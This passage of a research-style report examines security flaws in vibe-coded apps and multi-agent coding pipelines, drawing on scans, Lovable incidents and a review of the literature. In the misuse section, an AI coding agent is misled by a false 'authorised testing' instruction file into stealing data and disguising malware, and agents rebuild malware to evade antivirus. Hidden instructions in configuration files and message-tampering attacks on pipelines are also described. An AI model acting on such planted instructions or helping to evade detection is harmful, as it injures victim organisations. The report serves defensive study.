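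The researchers expanded the experiment to 1,680 runs for the revised version. They still concluded that better harnesses and prompts reduce the risk somewhat but do not eliminate it, and that agents often recognise a danger and deliver the unsafe code anyway.

### The RedAccess scan

An attacker usually has to do something to exploit the flaws found in the academic audit, even if it is only typing a wrong password. RedAccess, an Israeli company, looked for applications that were already open to anyone, and described the results in an article for The Hacker News (2026). It found more than 380,000 publicly accessible "assets", meaning applications and other web content, on the main vibe-coding platforms. About 5,000 appeared to belong to companies, and more than 2,000 of those held sensitive corporate, operational or personal data without basic access controls. Some gave every visitor administrator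 privileges.

News outlets reported the 5,000 figure differently. According to PPC Land, WIRED reported that more than 5,000 applications had essentially no authentication and that close to 2,000 of these seemed to expose private data. Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026) reported that about 5,000 contained sensitive corporate data. That figure is probably too high, because RedAccess and WIRED both put the number with sensitive data at around 2,000, or 40% of the 5,000.

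Neither 40% nor 0.5% is a good estimate of the overall risk. The 40% applies only to a group that RedAccess had already selected. The 2,000 applications make up about 0.5% of all 380,000 assets, but many of those assets may have held no data worth protecting. The 2,000 might also leave out applications that exposed data but didn't look corporate enough to count, such as a private BMI calculator that revealed its users' weights.

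Axios confirmed some of the exposures by checking several applications itself. It found a Brazilian bank's internal financial information, details of clinical trials in the United Kingdom, and a British cabinet supplier's complete conversations with customers. RedAccess also described a hospital application with summaries of conversations between doctors and patients. Search engines had indexed many of the applications, so people could come across them by accident. Some of the applications Axios had seen went offline before it published, after the companies had received a warning.

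The total is harder to trust. RedAccess benefits from a large number because it sells a product that monitors how employees use such tools. In its article, the company explains why other kinds of security software miss the problem and ends by offering a free audit. The platforms, however, benefit from a smaller number. RedAccess did not explain in the article how it recognised corporate applications or decided what was sensitive, and Axios checked only a few cases.

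### The platforms' reply

Three of the four companies in the scan responded; Netlify did not. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said that users choose whether an application is public or private and can change the setting with a single click, and that public applications are supposed to be accessible. Base44 argued that a public application is no more evidence of a breach than a public web page, and added that the owners of two of the applications in question had made them public deliberately. Lovable said that it was investigating. eWeek's *Thousands of AI ‘Vibe Coding’ Apps May Expose Sensitive Medical, Business Data* (2026) reports that Lovable also stressed that developers are responsible for how they configure their applications.

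They also objected to how RedAccess behaved. Masad wrote that it had contacted Replit less than 24 hours before talking to the press, according to Security Boulevard's *Thousands of Vibe-Coded Apps Exposing Corporate, Personal Data* (2026), while Base44 and Lovable complained that they had not received the applications' addresses. The complaint about addresses is reasonable, because a platform needs them to identify the owners and warn them.

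The companies are right that an application is not flawed just because it is public. Most websites are public on purpose, and an outsider cannot always tell whether an owner meant to publish something. Base44's two examples suggest that RedAccess misjudged some owners' intentions.

The reply is much weaker as an answer for people who cannot judge the settings. RedAccess's researchers told Axios that some of the tools made applications public unless the user changed the setting. Changing it with a single click is easy only for someone who knows that the setting exists and what it does. An employee who builds a tool for five colleagues and sends them the link may well assume that only those five can open it. Many people never change a default, so the company that sets it makes the decision for them. If the default were private, users who wanted a public application could make it public with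 one click.

The privacy setting also solves only part of the problem. An online BMI calculator meant for strangers has to be public, so its users depend on the access rules inside the program, which the setting cannot fix. Flaws in such rules, known as broken access control, are the most common type in the academic audit.

Deng and colleagues describe the underlying problem as a misalignment of responsibility, since many systems still leave the user responsible for the quality of the agent's design and for the security review. This suits professional developers, who can read the code and know what to look for, but not the first-time users to whom app builders advertise. RedAccess's chief executive, Dor Zvi, made a similar point to Axios, saying he did not think it was feasible to teach the whole world about security.

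Replit released two security products, Security Agent and Auto-Protect, in the weeks before the scan became public. Security checks are a better response than a reminder about settings, provided they run without the user asking for them.

An owner can test for the simplest failures herself. She can open the application's address in a private browser window without signing in to see what a stranger sees, and she can enter a wrong password to check that it is rejected. She can also create two accounts and try to reach the first one's entries from the second, although this will catch only the mistakes that are visible on the page. An attacker can send requests directly to the server, and testing how it responds to them requires technical skill.

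## Reported incidents and misuse

Deng and colleagues searched live applications for flaws, whereas incident reports start with a problem someone noticed, such as a site that gave a stranger its users' addresses or a criminal who sold ransomware. Several of the best-documented cases involving app builders concern Lovable, and in most of them the software was vulnerable even though nobody had attacked the build. Some of the clearest evidence that people deliberately use AI to write malware comes from Anthropic's reports on the misuse of its own models.

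### CVE-2025-48757

In a traditional web application, a server between the visitor and the database controls what data the visitor can access. Applications built with Lovable mostly do without this step. The browser sends its requests directly to a database hosted by Supabase, a separate company, along with a key that every visitor's browser receives. The key is public by design, so protection has to come from row-level security, the database's rules about who may read or change each row.

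Suppose an online BMI calculator has stored three results:

| Row | Owner | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana | 61 kg |
| 2 | Ben | 84 kg |
| 3 | Ana | 60 kg |

When Ana signs in, the page requests only her rows, 1 and 3. But she could alter the request in her browser to ask for every row. If a database rule restricts each row to its signed-in owner, she still gets only rows 1 and 3, and someone who has not signed in gets nothing. If row-level security is off, or the rule is so loose that it lets everybody through, anyone can get all three rows.

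In *Statement on CVE-2025-48757*, Palmer (2025) reports discovering the problem on 20 March 2025 while looking at Linkable, a Lovable-built site that turns LinkedIn profiles into web pages. By changing one request, he could read the email addresses of about 500 users. The next day, he and a colleague ran a script that tried the same thing on 1,645 projects from Lovable's public showcase. In 170 of them (10.3%), strangers could access data such as names, phone numbers, payment details and API keys. The script checked only home pages, so it may have missed flaws behind a login.

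Palmer worked for Replit, a competitor of Lovable, and had an interest in publicising the flaw, but another engineer found it independently. That engineer posted on 14 April that he had extracted home addresses, personal debts and API keys from several showcased sites in 47 minutes (Albergotti, 2025, *The hottest new vibe coding startup may be a sitting duck*).

Lovable first replied that there was no issue. According to Palmer, the company confirmed receipt of his email but never answered it, and he published the vulnerability on 29 May, after a 45-day notice period. Lovable then wrote on X that it was not yet where it wanted to be on security. It also disputes the vulnerability's official record, NIST's *CVE-2025-48757 Detail* (2025), which notes Lovable's position that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their own application's data.

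That position is hard to reconcile with what Lovable told customers in April, when it wrote that a site built with its service was "pretty much guaranteed to be secure". Albergotti adds that Lovable also suggested a human security review for sensitive data, but a customer who believed the assurance would have had little reason to pay for one. Alex Stamos, the chief information security officer of the security company SentinelOne, told Albergotti that it is possible to let visitors query a database directly, but that the odds of doing it correctly are "extremely low".

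The flaw persisted after 2025. In January 2026, outsiders got into Moltbook, a vibe-coded social network, within three days of its launch. A Supabase database without row-level security exposed 1.5 million access tokens and 35,000 email addresses, according to The Next Web's *Lovable left thousands of projects exposed for 48 days*. Cybernews' *Apps built on Lovable AI expose passport details and 200,000 chat messages* describes a later scan of 159,041 Lovable projects by the German security firm Crissy Field. Of the 34,545 that used Supabase, 24,664 returned database records without a login. Some of those records, such as a restaurant's menu, may have been meant to be public, but one service provider's database exposed more than 1,000 passport records.

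Lovable called this a known, industry-wide problem with how people configure Supabase, and findings from the security company UpGuard offer some support for that. Origo's *Több mint 16 ezer adatbázis maradt nyitva* (2026) reports that UpGuard found 16,326 readable Supabase databases in September 2026 and stressed that AI had not necessarily built all the applications behind them. One database belonged to a Canadian immigration service and contained 884 passwords in plain text.

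### The education app

In February 2026, the technology entrepreneur Taimur Khan reported 16 vulnerabilities, six of them critical, in an education app that Lovable hosted and featured on its Discover page. The app, which had more than 100,000 views, exposed 18,697 user records, including 4,538 student accounts from institutions such as UC Berkeley and UC Davis. According to The Next Web, some users were likely minors.

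The worst flaw was an inverted login check that blocked signed-in users and gave everyone else full access. In the BMI calculator, this would let anyone read the weight history without signing in, while Ana could not open her own after signing in. A small coding mistake, such as a missing "not", is enough to cause this. An owner who tried the app while signed in should have been blocked, so perhaps the check guarded functions that the app's pages seldom used.

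This is another case of vulnerable software produced without an attack on the build. TechRadar's headline, *Vibe coding service Lovable accused of hosting malware-ridden apps*, describes it as malware, but the article reports only security flaws. Nobody has claimed that the app was written to harm its users.

Khan reported the flaws through Lovable's support channel, and Lovable closed his ticket without replying. According to SC Media's *Lovable platform faces scrutiny over app vulnerabilities and data leak*, Lovable held that users are responsible for dealing with security problems before they publish. That argument is weaker here than in the CVE dispute, because Lovable had promoted this app to visitors.

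### The exposure of Lovable projects in 2026

On 20 April 2026, a security researcher who posts as @weezerOSINT disclosed that Lovable users could read the source code of other people's projects and the conversations used to build them. Two days later, Lovable published its own account, *Our response to the April 2026 incident* (2026), which differs from the researcher's on several points.

| | The researcher's version, as reported by The Next Web | Lovable's version |
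|---|---|---|
| Duration | 48 days, from 3 March to 20 April | 3 February to 20 April, which is 76 days |
| First report | 3 March | 22 February, from one of several researchers |
| Who had access | Anyone with a free account | Any Lovable user who had the project's link |
| What they could read | Profiles, source code, chats and database credentials | Source code and chats of public projects |
| Cause | A missing permission check, which Lovable fixed for new projects only | A change to the backend that undid earlier protections |

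By Lovable's own dates, the exposure lasted longer than 48 days. It began four weeks before this researcher's report, which is when the 48-day count starts.

The disagreement about the fix may be a misunderstanding. According to The Stack, the researcher tested two projects on the day of the disclosure and found a new one blocked and an older one open. The researcher concluded that Lovable had fixed only the new projects. But the new project may have been blocked because it was private. Lovable had made all new projects private by default in November 2025, and the faulty change affected public projects.

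Lovable writes that private projects were never affected, but does not discuss what the exposed code contained. Any credentials in that code are the more serious concern, because a reader who found a database password could use it to read the database. The researcher demonstrated something like this with the project of Connected Women in AI, a Danish nonprofit, whose database held names, job titles and payment-service customer numbers. The Next Web does not specify which kind of credential gave access. If it was only Supabase's public key, weak row-level security must have contributed.

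Lovable fixed the fault within two hours of the public report, but had taken much longer to learn of it. HackerOne, which handles Lovable's vulnerability reports, had closed every earlier report on the subject because Lovable's outdated documents still described public chats as intended. In its first public reply, Lovable denied that there had been a data breach. It later called that reply dismissive and accepted the blame for the documents.

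Of the four outcomes, this case is closest to harm to the account in which the build takes place, but even that fits poorly because the platform caused the harm, not the build. The finished applications were not necessarily flawed, and no agent did harm while building them. A customer who had pasted a password or a client's details into the chat could have lost them even if her BMI calculator was safe.

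### Malware from people with few technical skills

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) describes a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold AI-generated ransomware. This is the clearest real example here of a user deliberately obtaining malicious software. The full report, Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), concludes that people with few technical skills had used AI to develop ransomware, which would previously have taken years of training. The seller's basic skills may still have been enough to tell whether the program worked. Anthropic can read the conversations behind such a case, so it is well placed to judge how much the AI contributed, but outsiders cannot check its judgement.

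The same report describes in more detail a criminal who used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers and emergency services, and threatened to publish it. Ransom demands were usually between $75,000 and $500,000 but occasionally higher. Claude Code also wrote malware, disguised it as ordinary Microsoft tools, and tried new disguises when the first ones failed. The criminal had given the agent a standing instruction file that falsely described the work as authorised security testing. Anthropic banned the accounts and began to build a detector for this kind of activity. The report does not describe the criminal as unskilled, and most of the harm came from what the agent did on the victims' networks rather than from software it gave the criminal.

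Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, found that AI directly carried out or coordinated most of the cyber operations Anthropic chose to describe, often through multi-agent frameworks. One group used agents to monitor whether security products recognised its malware. When a product did, agents changed and rebuilt the malware until it went undetected.

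This resembles the loop between coder and tester in ChatDev, with the victim's antivirus software in place of the tests. It is the closest of these cases to a multi-agent pipeline that produces malicious software. But its operators were skilled. Anthropic links them to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian espionage group. They also used AI to build a phishing platform that imitated government organisations.

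Other operators in the 2026 report, including a political activist who used stolen API keys, had fewer resources. Anthropic believes that campaigns like theirs would have required many skilled people a year earlier. In a separate analysis of 832 accounts banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic concluded that orchestration, meaning how well offenders get AI systems to carry out an operation, now separates high-risk offenders from low-risk ones better than technical skill, which no longer does. If that is right, knowing how to direct several agents may matter more to a criminal than knowing how to program.

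### Were several agents involved, and had anyone tampered with them?

The number of agents that wrote the affected Lovable applications is unknown. Lovable had introduced subagents that work in parallel by the middle of 2026, according to CommunityOne's *50M Projects Built on Lovable*, but this is little evidence of how applications were built in 2025 or early 2026. Anthropic's summary of the ransomware case gives no sign of more than one agent.

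None of these incidents is a confirmed case of a compromised agent delivering malicious software to an innocent user, and the backdoored LiteLLM package is not known to be one either. Researchers have demonstrated parts of such an attack. Pillar Security, for example, hid instructions in the configuration files that Cursor and GitHub Copilot read, according to The Next Web.

A real case would also be hard to recognise. The owner of an app, such as a BMI calculator, would first have to discover the hidden code. An investigator would then have to trace it to an agent's altered instructions and rule out a bad package, a stolen password and an ordinary model mistake. Only the company that runs a commercial app builder has the records needed to do that for apps built with it.

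### Security scans and new default settings

Platforms have changed a good deal since the first of these incidents. Replit introduced Security Agent and Auto-Protect in 2026, and the table lists changes at Lovable and Supabase.

| Date | Change | What it protects |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Lovable adds a security scan before publication | The published application |
| November 2025 | Lovable makes all new projects private by default | Source code and chats |
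| April 2026 | Lovable offers penetration tests (simulated attacks) with the security firm Aikido | The published application |
| April 2026 | Lovable makes existing public projects private, except its official templates | Source code and chats |
| 2026 | Supabase makes accidental exposure of new databases less likely | The database |

Lovable's privacy defaults have improved. In its early days, every project on the free plan was public, and customers had to pay to make one private. Many thought "public" meant only that people could visit their finished site. Lovable now explains that separate settings control who can see the project and who can visit the published application, but neither setting replaces row-level security.

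Palmer criticised Lovable's first security scan because it checked only whether an application had any row-level rule, not whether the rule was right. When he looked at Linkable again, a month after Lovable introduced the scan, he found rules that existed but were faulty. They now appeared to work for signed-in users, but a request with no sign-in information bypassed them, letting him read the data and add a record that marked his own account as paid. He does not mention whether anyone had run the scan on Linkable.

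Albergotti and Tangermann repeat the criticism in *Companies Are Discovering a Grim Problem With “Vibe Coding”*, but both took it from Palmer, so a competitor's employee is still its only source. The criticism also concerns the scan as it was in spring 2025. Crissy Field's results don't establish how good the later versions are, because the firm drew its projects from a web archive and many may be older than the improvements.

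The penetration tests that Dharampal-Hornby and Pratty report should in principle find more than a check for missing rules, because the tester tries to break in. However, the customer has to request a test and then act on the result. Supabase's change requires no action from the customer. Origo describes it as a way to reduce accidental exposure in newly created databases, so it leaves existing ones unchanged.

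### Why incident reports cannot give rates

Incident reports leave out the builds in which nothing went wrong, and they are a poor guide even to the number of cases.

The number of known cases depends heavily on whether researchers persist after their reports are closed. HackerOne closed several valid reports about Lovable's public projects, and Lovable closed Khan's ticket. Both problems became widely known because a researcher then went public, and nobody can count the researchers who gave up. Misuse is even harder to count because criminals have no reason to report their own successful malware. Anthropic says the cases it publishes are its most notable and novel, not typical ones. Its count of 832 banned accounts reflects detection as much as misuse, since it would rise if Anthropic got better at spotting offenders, even if their behaviour stayed the same.

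The scans have totals, but their percentages differ widely for what seems to be the same problem. Palmer found exposed data in 10.3% of showcased Lovable projects. UpGuard found 16,326 readable databases, about 5% of the roughly 300,000 web addresses it examined for signs of Supabase. Crissy Field's 24,664 projects are 71% of the Lovable projects that used Supabase, but 16% of all those it scanned. The 7,403 sites with readable email addresses are 21% and 5% of the same two totals. RedAccess's scan has the same difficulty.

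Exposed records have not necessarily been stolen. Crissy Field's researchers showed that they could read the records, but they did not show that a criminal had already done so. Two days after the disclosure in April 2026, Lovable was still working out which projects strangers had opened.

Lovable's frequent appearance in these reports does not prove that it is the least safe app builder. It has millions of users and a public showcase, which makes its projects easy to find and test, and the first person to test them in bulk worked for a rival. These reports mention no published comparison based on the same scan of equally large samples from Replit or Base44.

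## Why single-model code generation has been studied more

In November 2025, Wang and colleagues published an attack on three pipelines and called the security risks of such systems "largely unexplored". Surveys of the field mostly support that claim, but researchers had attacked individual pipelines before, and many more studies have appeared since.

### From Copilot to complete pipelines

Researchers began testing single models almost as soon as a product was available. GitHub released Copilot, a tool that suggests code as a programmer types, in June 2021. Two months later, Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues reported in *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (2021) that about 40% of the programs Copilot had completed were vulnerable.

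The researchers wrote 89 unfinished programs, each designed so that an obvious completion could contain a particular type of weakness. Copilot suggested up to 25 completions for each, which gave 1,689 usable programs. The researchers checked each program for that one weakness, using CodeQL where possible and reading the code themselves otherwise. They did not check whether the programs worked as intended.

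The 40% figure is now a historical result from a preview version of Copilot, built on a descendant of GPT-3 and tested in situations where mistakes were likely. Pearce and colleagues deliberately left out weaknesses that depend on more than one file. In a BMI calculator, their method might catch a line that mishandles a user's name, but not a missing rule about who may read users' stored weights if that rule belongs in another file.

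Other researchers could easily reuse the scenarios, which were designed in 2021 and still in use in 2026. One group rewrote them as plain-language requests in a dataset called LLMSecEval. Morkonda, Selim and Assal (2026), in *Security of LLM-generated Code*, gave 81 of these requests to seven tools, including GPT-4o and Gemini, and found flaws of high or critical severity in the vast majority of the answers.

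The benchmark *RedCode* (2024) shifted testing from models to agents. It uses 4,050 prompts to test whether an agent will run risky code. Another 160, based on types of malware, test whether it will write harmful code. The agents work in an isolated container, and scripts check what they did. As Wang and colleagues point out, RedCode tests agents one at a time, so it cannot show what happens when one agent hands its work to another.

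No single study marks the start of research on complete pipelines.

| Study | Date | System | What the researchers examined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tian and colleagues | 2023 | ChatDev | Whether agents answer openly harmful requests |
| Gan and colleagues | November 2024 | ChatDev | Plausible threats, without an experiment |
| He and colleagues | February 2025 | MetaGPT and ChatDev, among others | Altered messages between agents |
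| Wang and colleagues | November 2025 | ChatDev, MetaGPT and AgentVerse | Malicious functions hidden in ordinary applications |
| Bowers and colleagues | December 2025 | Their own coder, reviewer and tester | Altered code |
| Bai and colleagues | 2026 | MetaGPT, ChatDev and five other systems | Ordinary flaws, with no attacker |

Nine months before Wang et al.'s study, He et al. attacked two of the same three pipelines, MetaGPT and ChatDev, by altering messages between agents. The attack succeeded more than 75% of the time in MetaGPT, and every time on a set of software development tasks. In ChatDev, it failed when they intercepted messages from the chief executive or chief product officer agent. They think this is because ChatDev fixes the goal and expected output of each phase. Wang et al.'s study was new in combining hidden malware, ordinary requests and three complete pipelines, with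 the attacker either outside or inside the system.

Papers often claim to be the first on their subject, but this is weak evidence that others have neglected it, because authors can define a subject narrowly enough to make almost any study the first. Deng and colleagues describe their audit as the first systematic study of the security of vibe-coded applications. In 2025, however, Waseem and colleagues had already examined vibe-coded prototypes, and Palmer had scanned Lovable projects. Neither audited the full code of hundreds of live applications, so the claim may be true if "systematic" is read narrowly.

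Work on systems with several agents grew in 2026. *SoK: When Safe Agents Fail Together* (2026), a September survey, lists 82 works on emerging questions in addition to its main collection, although it covers all kinds of multi-agent systems, not just those that build software. Researchers also continued to test single models. *Broken by Default* (2026) used 500 prompts, 100 for each of five categories of weakness. In August, *Prompt Structure Redistributes, Not Reduces* (2026) examined how prompt structure affects the weaknesses in Python code.

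### What the reviews found

Rasheed and colleagues provide the best count of how often research on these pipelines deals with security. Their study is a multi-vocal review, meaning it covers both peer-reviewed papers and "grey" literature, such as blog posts, company reports and preprints. They searched for peer-reviewed work in June 2025 and grey literature in September 2025, and included 74 peer-reviewed and 40 grey sources.

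Of the review's 114 sources, 11 report problems with security or privacy, compared with 26 for correctness and reliability and 15 for computing costs. The review's tables name only ten of those 11. Seven of the ten are among the review's 40 grey literature sources, and three are among its 74 peer-reviewed ones. Eight sources, all peer-reviewed, call for future work on security, and none of them is among those ten. So roughly one source in six raises security at all, and most of the peer-reviewed papers that do only call for future work on it.

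The choice of tests is even more lopsided. Of the 52 sources that used a benchmark, 29 used the short Python problems of HumanEval, and only two used a benchmark that Rasheed and colleagues class as a security benchmark. One of those two used RedCode and the other LLMSecEval, which comes from the Copilot study. Researchers who tested the security of a pipeline's code therefore used tests made for a single model or agent.

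Rasheed and colleagues want security to be a regular part of evaluation. They ask for studies of where attackers can get in, how vulnerabilities spread through a system and how well defences work in realistic projects. The sources they reviewed also suggest isolated environments, agents that specialise in security and clearer rules about what each agent may do.

The review is imperfect evidence of neglect. It did not count studies of single models, so it cannot show which subject gets more attention. Its search terms concerned code generation, not attacks, and may have missed security papers that use other terms. Terminology does seem to divide the field. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, which covers 39 papers, lists differences in terminology as one of five gaps between its sub-fields. Rasheed and colleagues also describe LLMSecEval as a test of malicious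 scenarios such as prompt injection, although its requests are for ordinary code in which mistakes are likely. Their search ended before most of the pipeline studies appeared.

*A Survey on Agentic Security* found in October 2025 that research on agents was still mostly about single agents, followed by multi-agent designs, and that communication between agents was among the features researchers had attacked and tested least. *SoK: AI Secure Code Generation* (Patir, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reviewed work on secure code from 2021 to June 2026 and found that most benchmarks still test isolated functions. The claim that multi-agent systems have been neglected was therefore largely right in 2025. It is less true now, though tests of complete applications are still scarce.

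Security guidance has a similar gap. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) compared 16 security frameworks with a list of risks in multi-agent systems. The highest-scoring framework, from OWASP's project on agents, covered 65.3% of the risks. That figure depends on the list, which came from threat modelling assisted by generative AI and was then reviewed by experts.

### Likely causes

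The sources document many conditions that make pipelines hard to study, but they seldom show that these conditions discouraged researchers. The last column of the table marks where the explanation depends on inference.

| Possible cause | What sources document | What is inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks use one prompt and one answer | Most security benchmarks test isolated functions (Patir and colleagues) | Researchers chose single models because the tests already existed |
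| No agreed test of a whole application | Tests that run attacks against complete applications are recent and few (Patir and colleagues) | The lack of a standard test delayed work on pipelines |
| Outputs vary | Applications differ so much that conventional scanners struggle (Deng and colleagues) | The same difficulty put researchers off testing pipelines |
| Audits are expensive | Deng and colleagues sampled 200 applications to limit the work | Other groups avoided audits for the same reason |
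| Frameworks and models change quickly | 32 reviewed studies used older GPT models and cannot be repeated exactly (Rasheed and colleagues) | Change hinders research on pipelines more than research on single models |
| Commercial designs are closed | Companies do not publish much of their security research (*A Survey on Agentic Security*) | Outsiders would test more if they knew the designs |
| Researchers score pipelines on whether the software works | Evaluations concentrate on functional correctness (Rasheed and colleagues) | How much this contributed to the gap |

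The last cause has the best support. Rasheed and colleagues sorted the reasons for using several agents into nine categories, such as better performance and handling complex tasks, and none is security. Researchers who want to show that a pipeline writes better code will naturally measure whether the code works.

Existing tests are also hard to apply to a complete application. When every model has to fill in the same function, one set of tests works for all the answers. But two pipelines asked for a BMI calculator may produce a desktop program and a website, and even two runs of the same pipeline may use different file names, databases and URLs. Testers have to write a new attack for each version or specify the design in advance. A detailed specification makes the test fairer, but it removes the system's freedom to make its own design choices, which is what makes plain-language requests risky.

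The resources required are another reason. Pearce and colleagues ran their whole experiment on one PC. Deng and colleagues' revised audit used 2.85 billion tokens, about 14 million per application, in addition to the manual checks. Auditing all 984 live applications in their collection at the same rate would have taken about 14 billion tokens.

Closed designs and rapid change are weaker explanations, because they affect single models as well. Copilot was a closed product, and Pearce and colleagues tested its output even though they could not find out exactly how it chose its suggestions or what its default settings were. Outsiders can also test an app builder's output, but they cannot tell which agent introduced a flaw. Because some company research is unpublished, the gap in knowledge may be smaller than the gap in publications.

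Single-model code generation has been studied more partly because it had a head start. Copilot appeared two years before ChatDev and MetaGPT. But age alone doesn't explain the difference, because the Copilot study came two months after the product, while the first broad attack study of complete pipelines came about two years after ChatDev and MetaGPT.

### How much single-model research already covers

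There is a good case that studies of single models already capture much of the risk, which would make the gap matter less. A language model writes the code however many agents a pipeline has, and models make similar mistakes in many settings. *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (2026) examined scripts from three platforms, of the kind a non-expert might request. Every script had vulnerabilities, and the differences between the platforms were small. However, Claude Code reviewed the scripts, and false alarms could have made them look less secure than they are.

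*WildCode Revisited* (2025) analysed code that ChatGPT had written for real users and reached much the same conclusion as earlier studies that used invented requests. It also found that users ask few questions about security.

Patir and colleagues tested this more directly by running the same model on single functions and on the server side of complete web applications. Some weaknesses were common at both levels, including path traversal, in which a visitor reaches files outside the permitted folder, and cross-site scripting, in which an attacker's script runs in other people's browsers. Missing authorisation stood out only in the applications. That fits the audit by Deng and colleagues, in which broken access control was the most common type of flaw, although the two benchmarks cover different lists of weaknesses.

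The table shows how GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini did with a plain request, with a reminder about security, and as an agent that could use files and run commands. A program counts as secure if it withstands a set of prepared attacks.

| Task | Setting | Works | Works and is secure | Secure share of working programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single functions | Plain request | 84.9% | 60.5% | 71.3% |
| Single functions | Security reminder | 82.4% | 72.3% | 87.8% |
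| Single functions | Agent | 96.6% | 91.6% | 94.8% |
| Web applications | Plain request | 52.6% | 34.2% | 65.0% |
| Web applications | Security reminder | 53.8% | 38.3% | 71.1% |
| Web applications | Agent | 58.2% | 41.8% | 71.9% |

Multiplying the "works" column by the last column gives the share of programs that work and are secure. For web applications with a plain request, this is 0.526 × 0.650, or 34.2%. Patir and colleagues avoid reporting security without also considering whether the program works, because attacks on a program that never starts always fail, which would make broken programs look safe.

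Both remedies helped with both functions and web applications, but the effect was smaller for applications. Working as an agent raised the share of secure, working programs by 31 percentage points for functions but by less than 8 for web applications. Someone who saw only the result for functions might think the problem was nearly solved. The tasks also differ in programming language and type of weakness, so program size may not be the only reason for the smaller gain.

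### What needs a test of the whole pipeline

Studies of single models are a reasonable guide to the familiar mistakes a pipeline's coding agent will make inside a function. They also show that a model may answer questions about secure coding correctly and still write insecure code. In Patir and colleagues' tests, even models that often wrote insecure code scored at least 86% on such questions.

Single-model studies cannot show what happens between agents. The attack by He and colleagues worked on MetaGPT but failed at two positions in ChatDev, a difference that depends on how each pipeline passes on work. This also affects whether a privacy requirement gets from the designer to the coder, and whether a reviewer's objection can stop a release. A test with one prompt and one answer also leaves out the build machine and the live database. Researchers can study some attacks on the build machine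 using one agent with tools, but they need the complete pipeline to study hand-overs.

Research on how people use coding assistants is the least applicable to multi-agent systems. Morkonda and colleagues cite one experiment in which developers with an assistant were more likely to write insecure code and another that found no significant difference. In both, developers worked on the code themselves and could correct it, so neither result is a good guide to the safety of vibe-coded applications.
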